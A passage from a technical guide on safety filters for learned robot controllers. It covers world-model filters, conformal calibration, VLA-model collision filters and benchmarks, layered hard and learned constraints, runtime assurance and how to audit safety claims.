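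3. A second network learns a value V(z), the lowest ℓ that will occur if the robot does its best from now on. This is the same value as in exact reachability, except that the world model's predictions replace known equations of motion. The network learns by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills. The same training produces a backup policy.
4. In operation, the world model predicts the latent that would follow the proposed command. If V is above a threshold there, the robot executes the command. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

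In theory the threshold could be zero. The researchers used 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays.

The first test of the method used a simulated car with three state variables, for which it was possible to compute exactly which states were safe. The image-based filter wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which avoiding it was possible. A network that received the exact state avoided it from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

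In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced how often a block fell from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in every run where no block fell. With the stricter setting of an alternative filter based on the estimated risk of failure, a block fell in 22% of runs, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70%.

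### A bag of Skittles

In the hardware test, a Franka arm handled an open bag of Skittles, and spilling even one counted as a failure. The training data were 1,000 runs with random commands, 150 runs in which a person picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which the person spilled Skittles. The data had to include spills because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

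The researchers tested the filter with two control policies trained on human demonstrations. They deliberately made one bad by training it on demonstrations that lifted the bag from its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out.

| | Runs with a spill, out of 15 | Size of the spills |
|---|---|---|
| Bad policy alone | 11 | Often about 85% of the bag |
| Bad policy with filter | 4 | One Skittle in three runs, 24% of the bag in the fourth |
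| Good policy alone | 1 | One Skittle |
| Good policy with filter | 1 | One Skittle |

If the filter had no effect on the bad policy, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the filter very probably helped. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the exact confidence interval for the spill rate with the filter runs from 8% to 55%.

The same filter worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp pull on the bag's closed end, slowed sideways movements and didn't interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

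The researchers then replayed a recorded unsafe movement with other bags and with black cloth on the table. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on the black cloth, but failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but that the world model predicted their motion wrongly because it had never been trained on it. Using an empty cart's braking distance for a loaded cart is the same kind of error, but the world model has no equivalent number that someone could look up and correct.

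### Why the proof does not extend to spilled coffee

The obvious obstacle to verifying such a filter is the number of variables. The Skittles filter describes an image with 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, while the verification method of Vertovec and colleagues needed three million regions to handle only four variables.

Even with faster computers, a proof would need equations for how the machine and its surroundings move, and for the coffee the only such equations are those of the learned world model. The method can handle dynamics given by a neural network, so a proof about a small world model is conceivable. But it would only show that the filter prevents spills in the world model's predictions, and even a correct proof would not have helped with the M&M's. The proof would also rely on the classifier to define a spill. The researchers state that their filter has no formal assurance, because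 the world model, the classifier and the value function can all have errors.

### Calibrating the switch, then certifying whole runs

The statistical substitute is to measure the network's error and add a margin. Tabbara and colleagues, whose overtaking tests were described in the section on test data, do this in two stages.

The first stage sets the switching point using 10,000 states from separate simulated runs. For each state, it compares V(x), the network's estimate of how safe the backup policy will keep the car, with the safety the policy achieves when the simulator runs it from that state. The score is the amount by which the network overestimated safety, or zero if it didn't. Conformal calibration turns these scores into a margin q, and the filter switches to the backup policy when V − q is zero or less at the predicted next state.

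With a permitted error rate of 6%, the margin was 0.87 for the best of the five networks and 2.37 for the worst. If V is 1.5, the best network's filter lets the main controller continue because V exceeds its margin, while the worst network's filter switches away from it.

Even with a larger margin, the worst network's filter violated the constraint in 22% of runs, compared with 2% for the best network's and 46% with no filter. One likely reason is that a more cautious filter switches to the backup policy in states where that policy had little training. Changing when the backup takes over also changes which states the car visits, so the calibration examples, which came from runs with a margin of zero, are no longer exchangeable with the new cases.

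The second stage therefore tests the finished system on whole runs, without using the network's estimates. If k of N runs enter the failure set, the probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. All five networks combined had 2 failures in 50 runs, which gives 95% confidence that at least 88% of runs are safe. The test runs must not have been used to choose the margin.

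Only the second stage gives a guarantee per run, and that guarantee covers one combination of main controller, filter and starting conditions. It doesn't carry over to a new controller, because a new controller brings the machine into different states. Developers often present a safety filter as a part that works with any controller, but this is true only of the filtering mechanism.

### Three filters with the same miss rate

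The calibration methods above give one error rate for all hazards combined. An experiment by Mootz and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows that the error rates for individual hazards can differ greatly from the combined rate.

In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball to a goal through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The filter receives the ball's position and speed directly, but the block appears only in the camera image. Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is hazardous if it leads to contact with the block or a wall, either while the planner is pushing the ball or while the ball brakes afterwards. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazards.

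The researchers compared three places to get the latent from:

- The planner's encoder comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The jointly trained encoder comes from the same kind of world model, with the prediction of safety labels added to its training.
- The separate safety encoder is a smaller network trained only on the safety labels. The planner keeps using its own encoder.

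They trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to miss 2% of hazards, using one hazard from each of 598 episodes. The table shows the results on new data.

| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
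| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |

All three filters met the 2% target within sampling error, but the first accepted nearly a sixth of the actions that would have driven the ball into the block.

As with the quiet and busy aisles earlier, the overall rate can be low even when the rate for one uncommon kind of hazard is high. The conformal guarantee still held, because it bounds only the average rate over the mix of hazards in the calibration data.

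### The scene-pair test

The first filter caught 85% of block hazards, but even this separate figure overstates how well it works. To test whether it had detected the block at all, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair have the same ball position, speed and action, and differ only in the block's position, which makes the action hazardous in the first scene and harmless in the second. A filter passes if it refuses the action in the first scene and accepts it in the second.

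With the planner's encoder, the filter gave the same answer to both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing both in 484 and accepting both in 116. A test that counted only the hazards it caught would have scored it 81% (484 of 600), although the block had no effect on its decisions and it refused the safe scenes just as often.

The block was clearly visible in the images, but the encoder had left it out of the latents. The latents of the two scenes in a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of two unrelated scenes, so no classifier could have used the difference between them in practice. With the separate safety encoder, paired scenes were almost as far apart as unrelated ones. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed surprisingly little.

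The same test would work for the warehouse cart. Its developers could record the cart twice at the same place and speed, once with a dummy standing in the aisle and once with the dummy in a side bay. A filter that brakes in both cases may just be responding to the speed.

### Why a blind filter refuses more

An encoder that drops the block also causes false refusals. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent, the filter has to treat them alike, so a filter required to keep hazard acceptances rare will refuse both.

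Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and one hazard, all 90 count toward the overlap. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded hazard has to refuse those 90 safe actions too. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

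Real filters can make finer distinctions, which is why the first one refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size, and doubling the number of cells for the latent reduced it to about 85% for the planner's encoder and 37% for the safety encoder. The overlap is useful for ranking encoders on the same data but means little by itself.

The researchers also let the planner run with each filter for 150 episodes. A goal was reachable in 109 of them.

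| | Goals reached, where reachable | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's encoder | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder did far better on the task, but it also had the most contacts of the three filters, with contacts in 7% of episodes in total. The other two had fewer partly because they stopped the ball before it reached most goals. Whether the separate encoder is the best choice therefore depends on how serious a contact is.

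The evidence comes from one simulated maze and one type of world model, with only one training run for each of the first two encoders. The calibration data contained random actions, while a planner chooses actions for a purpose, so the 2% figure doesn't strictly apply to the planner runs. Braking worked in all 2,500 cases checked, but few real robots have such a dependable backup. These limitations don't weaken the main finding, since one example is enough to show that a filter can meet its overall miss rate without detecting a visible obstacle.

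### Thresholds that adapt during operation

A margin fixed before deployment can't respond to new conditions. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, published in April, let the filter adjust its margin after every step. Once the next camera image arrives, the filter recalculates the safety of the command it has just executed. If the first estimate was too high by more than the margin, the step counts as an error. The filter then updates an internal error allowance αₜ:

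αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower allowance means a wider margin. With the values from their experiments, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the allowance by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. One error thus cancels four correct steps, which keeps the long-run error rate near one in five.

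This holds even if conditions change, so the method doesn't need exchangeability, but the guarantee is weak. With these values, the error rate over T steps can exceed the target by up to 17/T, so it is at most about 22% over 1,000 steps but may reach 37% over 100. The errors can also come in clusters. After 80 correct steps in a row, the allowance rises from 0.2 to 1, where the margin is zero, so a long run without errors can leave the filter at its most lenient just before something goes wrong. It then takes 25 successive errors to bring the allowance back to zero, at which point the filter switches to the backup regardless of the estimate.

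An "error" here means that the network's estimate was too high compared with its own later estimate, not that a collision occurred. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and don't claim that the backup policy is safe.

In a simulated driving task with image inputs and runs of 1,000 steps, the car spent an average of 140 steps in states that the network rated unsafe when the filter used a fixed threshold, and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive filter, depending on α. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, but only 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with the adaptive filter. Because the step counts rely on the network's own ratings, they don't show how many collisions the adaptive filter prevented.

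### When the world model is wrong

A filter that compares two estimates from the same network can miss an error that affects both. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicts. The error score of Huriot and colleagues' method stayed at zero for several steps in the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe, a filter that checks for disagreement among several predictors, also failed, because all the predictors made the same mistake.

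Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent with the latent that the encoder computes from the next real image. The distance between the two latents rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. Their filter uses recent distances to set a radius around each new prediction. It then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on that latent. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

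The experiment used a real Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded throws. Each of four filters was tested on 20 throws that had originally succeeded and 20 that had missed, under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
| As in training | Many, with all four filters |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with the fixed threshold and Huriot and colleagues' method |
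| Camera images 10 steps (0.67 s) late | Twice as many with the new filter as with the next best |

Searching for the worst case increased the computation time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that runs at 15 steps per second. In a simulated task with a deliberately mismatched world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled without finishing.

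The guarantee again covers an average over time, and it limits prediction errors rather than failures. With the settings from the tomato experiment, the theorem gives a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus the 17/T allowance for short runs. This assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results, and Cao and Bansal state that it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

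They also describe the method as reactive, which is a problem for the warehouse cart. A cart that rolls at constant speed onto a wet floor moves just as its model predicts until it brakes. By then it is 1.4 m from a person and needs 2.4 m to stop. The car is a much easier case because the slippery zone changes its speed at once.

The method also depends on what information the encoder keeps. In the maze experiment, the planner's encoder dropped the block, so neither the predicted latent nor the one computed from the next image would contain it. The two latents would agree until the ball hit the block, so nothing would cause an adaptive filter to widen its margin. Only a test that moves the block and changes nothing else would reveal the problem beforehand.

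## Combining the three kinds in one robot

A robot that works near people and has a learned controller usually needs hard, statistical and learned constraints at the same time. One example is a kitchen robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm is holding a cup of water and has been instructed to put it on a tray, but an open laptop lies between the cup and the tray.

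### One command through five layers

1. **Policy.** The VLA model proposes moving the cup towards the tray at 0.2 m/s, straight over the laptop.
2. **Learned judgement.** A language model gets a list of the objects on the table and answers that a cup of water must not pass above a laptop.
3. **Geometric constraint.** Perception software finds the laptop in the camera images and marks the space above it as forbidden.
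4. **Barrier-function filter.** The cup is 5 cm from the forbidden space. With α = 2 per second, it may approach at no more than 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s, so the filter halves the speed.
5. **Independent limits.** A separate safety controller stops the arm if it exceeds 0.25 m/s or a set contact force. The corrected command is well below both limits, so the arm executes it.

The rule about the laptop is a learned constraint. The filter enforces it strictly at every step, but there is only statistical evidence that the rule and the laptop's estimated position are right. Only the speed and force limits are both hard and written by engineers.

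### Turning "not over the laptop" into a region

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built layers 2 to 4 for a real Franka arm. They call a rule like the one about the laptop a "semantic constraint" because it depends on what the objects are as well as where they are.

The software first combines 50 to 200 colour and depth images into a 3D map of labelled objects. It then queries the language model GPT-4o about each object separately. For the laptop, the questions include whether the cup may be above, under or around it, and whether the arm needs extra caution near it. The software repeats the questions about position and uses the majority answer. Another question is whether the arm may tilt the object it is holding.

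The software forbids the space above the laptop by copying the laptop's measured points, moving the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fitting a smooth shape around both sets. The barrier function is zero on the surface of this shape and positive outside it. For "be careful", the software reduces the permitted approach speed, in one demonstration to a quarter of the normal one.

The researchers steered the arm by remote control through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. Without a filter, the arm violated a constraint 11% to 70% of the time, depending on the combination. A filter that checked only for collisions reduced this to between 0% and 65%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero in all 40 runs. The system also worked with learned policies, though not VLA models, in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray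 can on a stove.

The zero shows that the filter enforces the rules it receives, but not that the rules are right. To check the rules themselves, Brunke and colleagues compared the language model's answers with a list of more than 50 correct rules. When they asked for all the rules at once, the model found 78% of them. When they asked separate questions, it found 99%, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct, so the arm would also follow many unnecessary ones. They tuned the prompt on this list, so the model may miss more rules in a new kitchen.

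### Two filters for VLA models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to the VLA model π0.5. A vision-language model names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the image. The filter then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart.

AEGIS was tested on its developers' own benchmark, SafeLIBERO, which has 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Across 1,600 episodes, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17% to 69%, and the share in which the arm completed its task from 58% to 68%. Avoiding collisions can also improve task completion because an arm that knocks something over often blocks its own way.

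The second filter, from *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), protects the whole arm and the object it is holding. It maps all the occupied space around the arm and computes a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle's surface. The researchers reran both filters on SafeLIBERO with the same collision checks.

| | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
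|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23% | 49% | 18% |
| AEGIS | 73% | 68% | 54% |
| VLPSA, held object not protected | 77% | 52% | 38% |
| VLPSA | 91% | 56% | 52% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so the two were about equal on tasks completed safely. Some of its failures occurred because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Most of the improvement over AEGIS came from protecting the held object. The simulation gave both filters the correct obstacle labels, so these figures exclude errors in the second layer.

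On a real Franka arm, VLPSA kept its barrier function positive while the arm put a banana in a bowl twice, with a person and a ball repeatedly getting in the way. This demonstration did not measure a failure rate.

Averages over many tasks can hide systematic failures. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for each task separately. In one group of SafeLIBERO tasks, AEGIS avoided collisions in 75% of episodes on average, but its rate in individual scenarios ranged from 32% to 100%.

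### What LIBERO-Safety measures

SafeLIBERO covers only collisions with objects. The similarly named benchmark by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, covers more kinds of harm, with 75 simulated tasks in five groups:

- grasping objects by a suitable part
- working with a simulated person
- avoiding clutter on a table
- avoiding a human hand that is holding something
- recognising dangerous instructions

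In the first four groups, an episode ends in failure as soon as the robot touches a forbidden object or presses too hard. The researchers trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of episodes, depending on the group and difficulty. The older OpenVLA never exceeded 22%.

Most failures were not collisions. In the hardest tasks with a human hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of episodes, collided in 10%, and failed in some other way in the remaining 39%, typically by stopping, moving back and forth until time ran out, or picking up the wrong object. Training on ten times as many demonstrations had reduced collisions only from 12.7% to 10%. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87% of episodes without any collisions, so most of the tasks were possible.

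A robot can also become less safe with little change in its success rate. When the researchers rearranged the objects on the table, success fell only from 58% to 56%, but collisions rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

The fifth group tests the learned judgement in the second layer, using two models built for reasoning about robot tasks. Each model received a picture and an instruction and had to classify the action as safe or unsafe.

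| Dangerous instructions refused | RoboBrain2.0 | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Harmful because of everyday physics | 40% | 72% |
| Harmful only in context | 20% | 36% |

These rates are far below the 99% that Brunke and colleagues reported for narrow questions about one pair of objects. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but asking narrow questions seems sensible. The score also counts only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

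### How the guarantee weakens

The filter's guarantee applies to its map of the kitchen. Suppose perception misses an object that matters in 2% of runs, and in another 0.5% it finds the object but misplaces it by more than the safety margin. In all other runs the map is good enough, and the filter prevents every violation. Then

P(violation) ≤ P(missed) + P(misplaced) = 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%.

The "hard" filter therefore supports only a statistical claim, that these two causes lead to violations in at most 2.5% of runs. An arm that does 240 runs a day could carry water over a laptop six times a day on average and still be within this bound. If the language model also fails to propose the rule in 1% of runs, the bound rises to 3.5%.

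The actual rate may be lower, because a perception error does no harm if the policy wasn't going to cross the laptop. If the policy would cross it in one run in five, independently of the errors, the rate is 0.5%. But the errors may not be independent of the policy's path. The policy also uses camera images, so both it and the filter could miss a black laptop on a black table. The 2.5% bound holds whether or not the two are independent.

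The percentages also need a unit, such as per object or per run. If they are per object and four objects on the table matter, the bound for a run is 10%.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if perception is accurate, and they attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested how much perception contributes. Their filter resembles AEGIS but also protects the wrist and forearm and tracks a moving obstacle. In the test with the largest sustained movement of the obstacle, the robot disturbed the obstacle in 46% of episodes without the filter and 22% with it. When the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and movement, the rate was still 18%, so better perception alone would have prevented only a small part of the remaining failures.

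The remaining failures probably came partly from the unguarded upper arm and the filter's approximate model of how the arm moves. The test was also strict, since moving the obstacle by a millimetre counted as a failure. Perception did cause some failures that did not show up in the average. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead.

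On a small real arm, the filter reduced contact with the obstacle from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16. The exact confidence interval for the contact rate with the filter is 4% to 46%, which is too wide to support a bound as low as 2.5%.

### Why the bottom layer does not inherit these errors

The independent limits don't use the map. The safety controller reads the arm's speed from sensors in the joints, and it measures force or estimates it from the motors. If perception misses the laptop, the arm may carry water over it, but at no more than 0.25 m/s. The probability that this limit fails depends on the safety controller's hardware and software, which engineers can rate with a Performance Level.

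The limits are independent only if the engineers design them that way. The safety controller needs its own processor and measurements, and the policy's software must not be able to change the controller's settings. If a shared power supply fails and disables the controller, the arm must stop.

Some designs lose this independence without anyone noticing. Suppose the arm may normally move at 1 m/s but must slow to 0.25 m/s when a neural network detects a person in the camera image. If the network misses the person, the safety controller still works correctly, but it enforces the 1 m/s limit instead of the lower one. A fixed limit of 0.25 m/s avoids this problem but slows the arm even when nobody is nearby.

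### Which layer may override which

A lower layer may restrict or replace any command from a higher layer, but a higher layer must not relax a limit set by a lower one. For example, a language model may add forbidden regions but must not remove one that an engineer defined.

Filters for robot arms need one exception, because an arm has to touch the object it picks up. In the hardware tests of VLPSA, an object detector identifies the target and the software removes it from the map of obstacles. A learned component thus switches off part of a hard constraint. If the detector mistakes a hand for the target, the filter no longer protects the hand, although the independent force limit still does.

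Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, reduce this risk with a filter that treats everything as an obstacle if no object clearly stands out as the target. The filter identifies the target from the parts of the image to which the VLA model gives most weight, and it updates the target and the obstacles at every step. In simulations with moving obstacles, collisions occurred in 27% of episodes with this filter, compared with 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start.

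Constraints in the same layer can also conflict. Suppose a person reaches towards the arm from the left, and the cup has to move right at 0.2 m/s or more to avoid their hand. The laptop is on the right, and its barrier function allows at most 0.1 m/s. No speed satisfies both constraints, and existing filters handle such conflicts differently. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, which here lets the hand run into it. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the policy's original command, which is the worst choice for a safety layer because it removes all protection when the situation is most difficult.

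A better method is to rank the constraints beforehand. The filter satisfies the most important constraint as well as it can, then the next one as well as it can without violating the first any further. If the person ranks above the laptop, the cup moves right at 0.2 m/s. Adding up weighted penalties is simpler but less reliable. With equal weights on the squared violations, the filter would choose 0.15 m/s and violate both constraints. Even with ten times the weight on the person, it would choose 0.19 m/s, which is still slightly too slow.

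Brunke and colleagues rank strict collision rules above the rule against tilting the cup, which the robot can break at a penalty. This is reasonable for cold water, but boiling water can injure someone if it spills, so the tilt rule should then rank with the other rules that protect people. The ranking should therefore depend on the severity of the harm, not the type of constraint, so someone has to decide it for each application.

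### When stopping is dangerous

For the warehouse cart, the last resort was always to brake. Many machines have no such simple option.

| Machine | What an immediate stop can do | Safer fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing humanoid | It falls if its motors switch off or its joints freeze in mid-step | Step into a stable stance, then crouch | Motor power and working balance control |
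| Car on a motorway | Traffic behind may hit it | Slow down gradually and pull onto the shoulder | Steering and a view of the road |
| Drone with rotors | It falls if the rotors stop, and from 20 m it hits the ground at about 20 m/s | Hover, then land in a clear place | Battery charge and a position estimate |
| Arm pressing on a hand | The hand stays trapped | Back away slowly | A way to detect the trapped hand |

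A driver behind the car who is travelling at 30 m/s, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 m to stop. If the car stops in its lane just past a bend, that driver may not have that much room.

An emergency stop that cuts the power is very reliable because it needs almost nothing else to work. A humanoid's fallback needs working motors and balance sensors to keep the robot from falling, and a fault in those parts may have caused the emergency. Its designers have to show that these parts are reliable enough, or keep people far enough away that a fall can't hurt them.

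### Runtime assurance

The usual way to organise a fallback is runtime assurance, an early form of which engineers call the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that does the work and that nobody has verified, such as a VLA model
- a simple controller that engineers have verified and that can keep the machine safe
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

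The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s, its simple controller can brake at 5 m/s², and switching takes 0.2 seconds. The drone travels 2 m during the switch and 10 m while braking, so the monitor has to act at least 12 m from the wall. It should return control only when the drone is well clear of that limit, or control will keep switching back and forth.

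Engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, so developers can retrain the complex controller every week without repeating the proof. Predictive filters with a backup policy use the same idea, while barrier filters usually adjust a command instead of handing over control.

Runtime assurance works best when the safe action is simple. Pulling a car onto the shoulder requires finding the shoulder and judging the traffic, so the backup controller needs much of the same perception whose errors the monitor was supposed to guard against. A controller that only brakes in the lane is easier to verify but less safe on a motorway.

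A backup controller that improves task success is not necessarily suitable for preventing harm. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) describes a recovery controller that steers a robot arm back to positions from which its learned policy can see and recognise its goal. On a real arm, it raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to about 86%. This could help when a filter pushes an arm into positions missing from the policy's training data, a problem Hu and colleagues observed with AEGIS. But the paper uses "safety" to mean completing the task, and an arm can do that while knocking over a glass.

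### What strict outer limits cannot catch

There is a strong case for strict limits on force, speed and distance. Testers can measure them directly, they stay valid when developers replace the policy, and they reduce the harm from errors that nobody foresaw. No matter how a VLA model misunderstands an instruction, a working safety controller prevents the arm from hitting someone at 2 m/s.

The main objection is that many harms involve no unusual force, speed or distance. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives an example in its test set, Libero-Harm. The ordinary instruction is to put a container on a stove, and the dangerous version adds that the container holds something flammable. The robot makes the same movements in both cases, so no limit on its motion could block the second without also blocking the first.

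Semantic constraints are a partial answer, because they express some of these harms as limits on distance. Once the system has identified a can as pressurised, it can keep the can away from the stove. But the system has to recognise the danger first, and a camera can't show whether a closed container holds water or solvent. What counts as harm also depends on the place. Ahmed and colleagues point out that spilled liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

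The objection is correct, so the operator shouldn't present the outer limits as protection against fire, poisoning or water damage, but it doesn't justify weakening them. Sometimes the operator can remove the hazard physically, such as by locking solvents in a cupboard or installing a stove that stays off unless a person unlocks it. For the remaining hazards, protection depends on the learned judgement in the second layer, and the operator can claim only the error rate that tests support.

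## Auditing: what to record, who checks it and when to check again

An audit is an independent check that a machine implements the constraint its maker claims, that evidence supports the claim, and that the evidence still applies. Each part can fail separately. The warehouse cart's maker may advertise a hard limit while the code relaxes it with a slack variable. The code may be right, but 3,000 test trips without contact are too few to support a claim of at most one contact in 10,000 trips. The code and the evidence may also both have been right until the operator started putting heavier loads on the cart.

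The auditor can work for the same company, but shouldn't have designed the constraint or report to the person who did.

### One record for every constraint

The same nine entries suit all three kinds of constraint. The table lists them for the cart. An engineer wrote the first two limits, and the third was learned from the workers' driving.

| Entry | Hard | Statistical | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
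| Exact statement | The cart never touches a person while it is moving | The cart touches a person in at most 1 trip in 10,000, with trips of up to ten minutes | The cart stays within the speed and distance boundary fitted to the workers' driving |
| Kind of promise | Every moment, for every disturbance within the bounds | Probability per trip, with 95% confidence | Every step for staying within the boundary, statistical for whether the boundary is right |
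| Source | Safety engineer, with the walking speed from ISO 13855 | Safety engineer, from the risk assessment | 40 hours of driving by six trained workers |
| Operating domain | Dry floors in aisles 1 to 12, up to 2 m/s, loads up to 200 kg | The mix of aisles, loads and shifts recorded at this warehouse | Aisles 1 to 12, up to 2 m/s, loads up to 200 kg, this model of cart |
| Assumptions | Braking of at least 1.9 m/s², reaction within 0.2 seconds, people no faster than 1.6 m/s and visible in time | Independent trips, and a future mix like the tested one | The workers drove safely, and the cart brakes as theirs did |
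| Evidence | Proof for the model, measured stops, fault injection | 30,000 test trips without contact | 149 independent dangerous test states, all rejected |
| Responsible person | Named safety engineer | Named test manager | Named owner of the data and the network |
| Versions | Filter software, brake type, proof file | Complete software release, trip log | Network, data set, labelling instructions |
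| Events that void the evidence | Wet floor, weaker brakes, slower computer | New software release, new mix of trips | Retraining, new brakes or loads, new aisles |

An auditor can use the record to check the code. Under the assumptions in the first column, a cart at 2 m/s needs 1.45 m to stop, and a person can walk 2.00 m towards it in that time. The code should therefore keep a gap of at least 3.46 m, allowing for rounding. If the code uses 3.32 m instead, someone has assumed braking of 2 m/s², and the code doesn't implement the recorded constraint.

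### What the machine has to log

For a hard constraint, the log must show whether the assumptions held. The cart should record its measured deceleration in every stop, since even one stop at 1.7 m/s² violates the braking assumption, whether or not anyone was near. It should also record the size and duration of each use of slack.

The log needs the raw gap, speed and deceleration as well as the barrier value h, because on a wet floor h can stay positive after a collision has become unavoidable. With the raw values, an auditor can recalculate h using the braking that the cart actually achieved.

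Recording how often the filter overrides the main controller is also useful. Suppose the filter replaced a command in 2 of every 100 trips before a controller update and in 9 of every 100 after it. The constraint still holds, but the cart now depends on the filter more often, so a fault in the filter is more likely to hurt someone.

Proof tests look for faults that would otherwise stay hidden. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test every T hours, a fault remains undiscovered for half an interval on average, so the safety function is out of order for about λT/2 of the time. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and a test every 4,000 hours, this is 0.2%. If the operator skips two tests in a row, it rises to 0.6%, so the record needs the date of every test.

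Auditing a statistical constraint requires counts of both trips and violations. Suppose the cart touches someone twice in 24,000 trips. A cart exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would average 2.4 contacts over that many trips, so the result doesn't refute the claim that the cart meets the limit, but it isn't enough to support it. With two contacts, the operator would need about 63,000 trips to be 95% confident that the cart meets the limit. The auditor should be able to record "undecided", because both "pass" and "fail" would be wrong here.

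The log should also record the conditions of each trip, so that the operator notices when the mix of conditions changes and the old violation rate no longer applies.

The record for a learned constraint should start with who drove the machine or labelled the data, which machine was used, and what instructions those people received. It should list errors separately for each type of hazard, because the overall miss rate can hide large differences between types. To help detect drift, it can also include how often the cart enters situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

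After a network is retrained, the auditor needs to compare it with the old one on the same test cases. If the old network missed 20 of 1,000 hazards and the new one misses a different 20, both have a miss rate of 2%. But the new network misses 20 hazards that the old one caught, and only a list of the changed decisions shows this.

### When to check again

The same change can invalidate one kind of evidence and leave another untouched.

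| Change | Hard | Statistical | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier loads | Measure stops again and recalculate the gap | Test trips with the new loads | Collect new demonstrations or recalculate the boundary |
| New main controller | Nothing, if the filter and its timing stay the same | Test whole trips again | Test whole trips again, since the controller may exploit gaps in the boundary |
| New version of the constraint or its filter | Repeat the proof and the timing tests | Test whole trips again | Repeat every test and list the changed decisions |
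| New aisles or shifts | Compare floors, slopes and sight lines with the assumptions | Recalculate the rate for the new mix, or test again | Check whether the demonstrations cover them |
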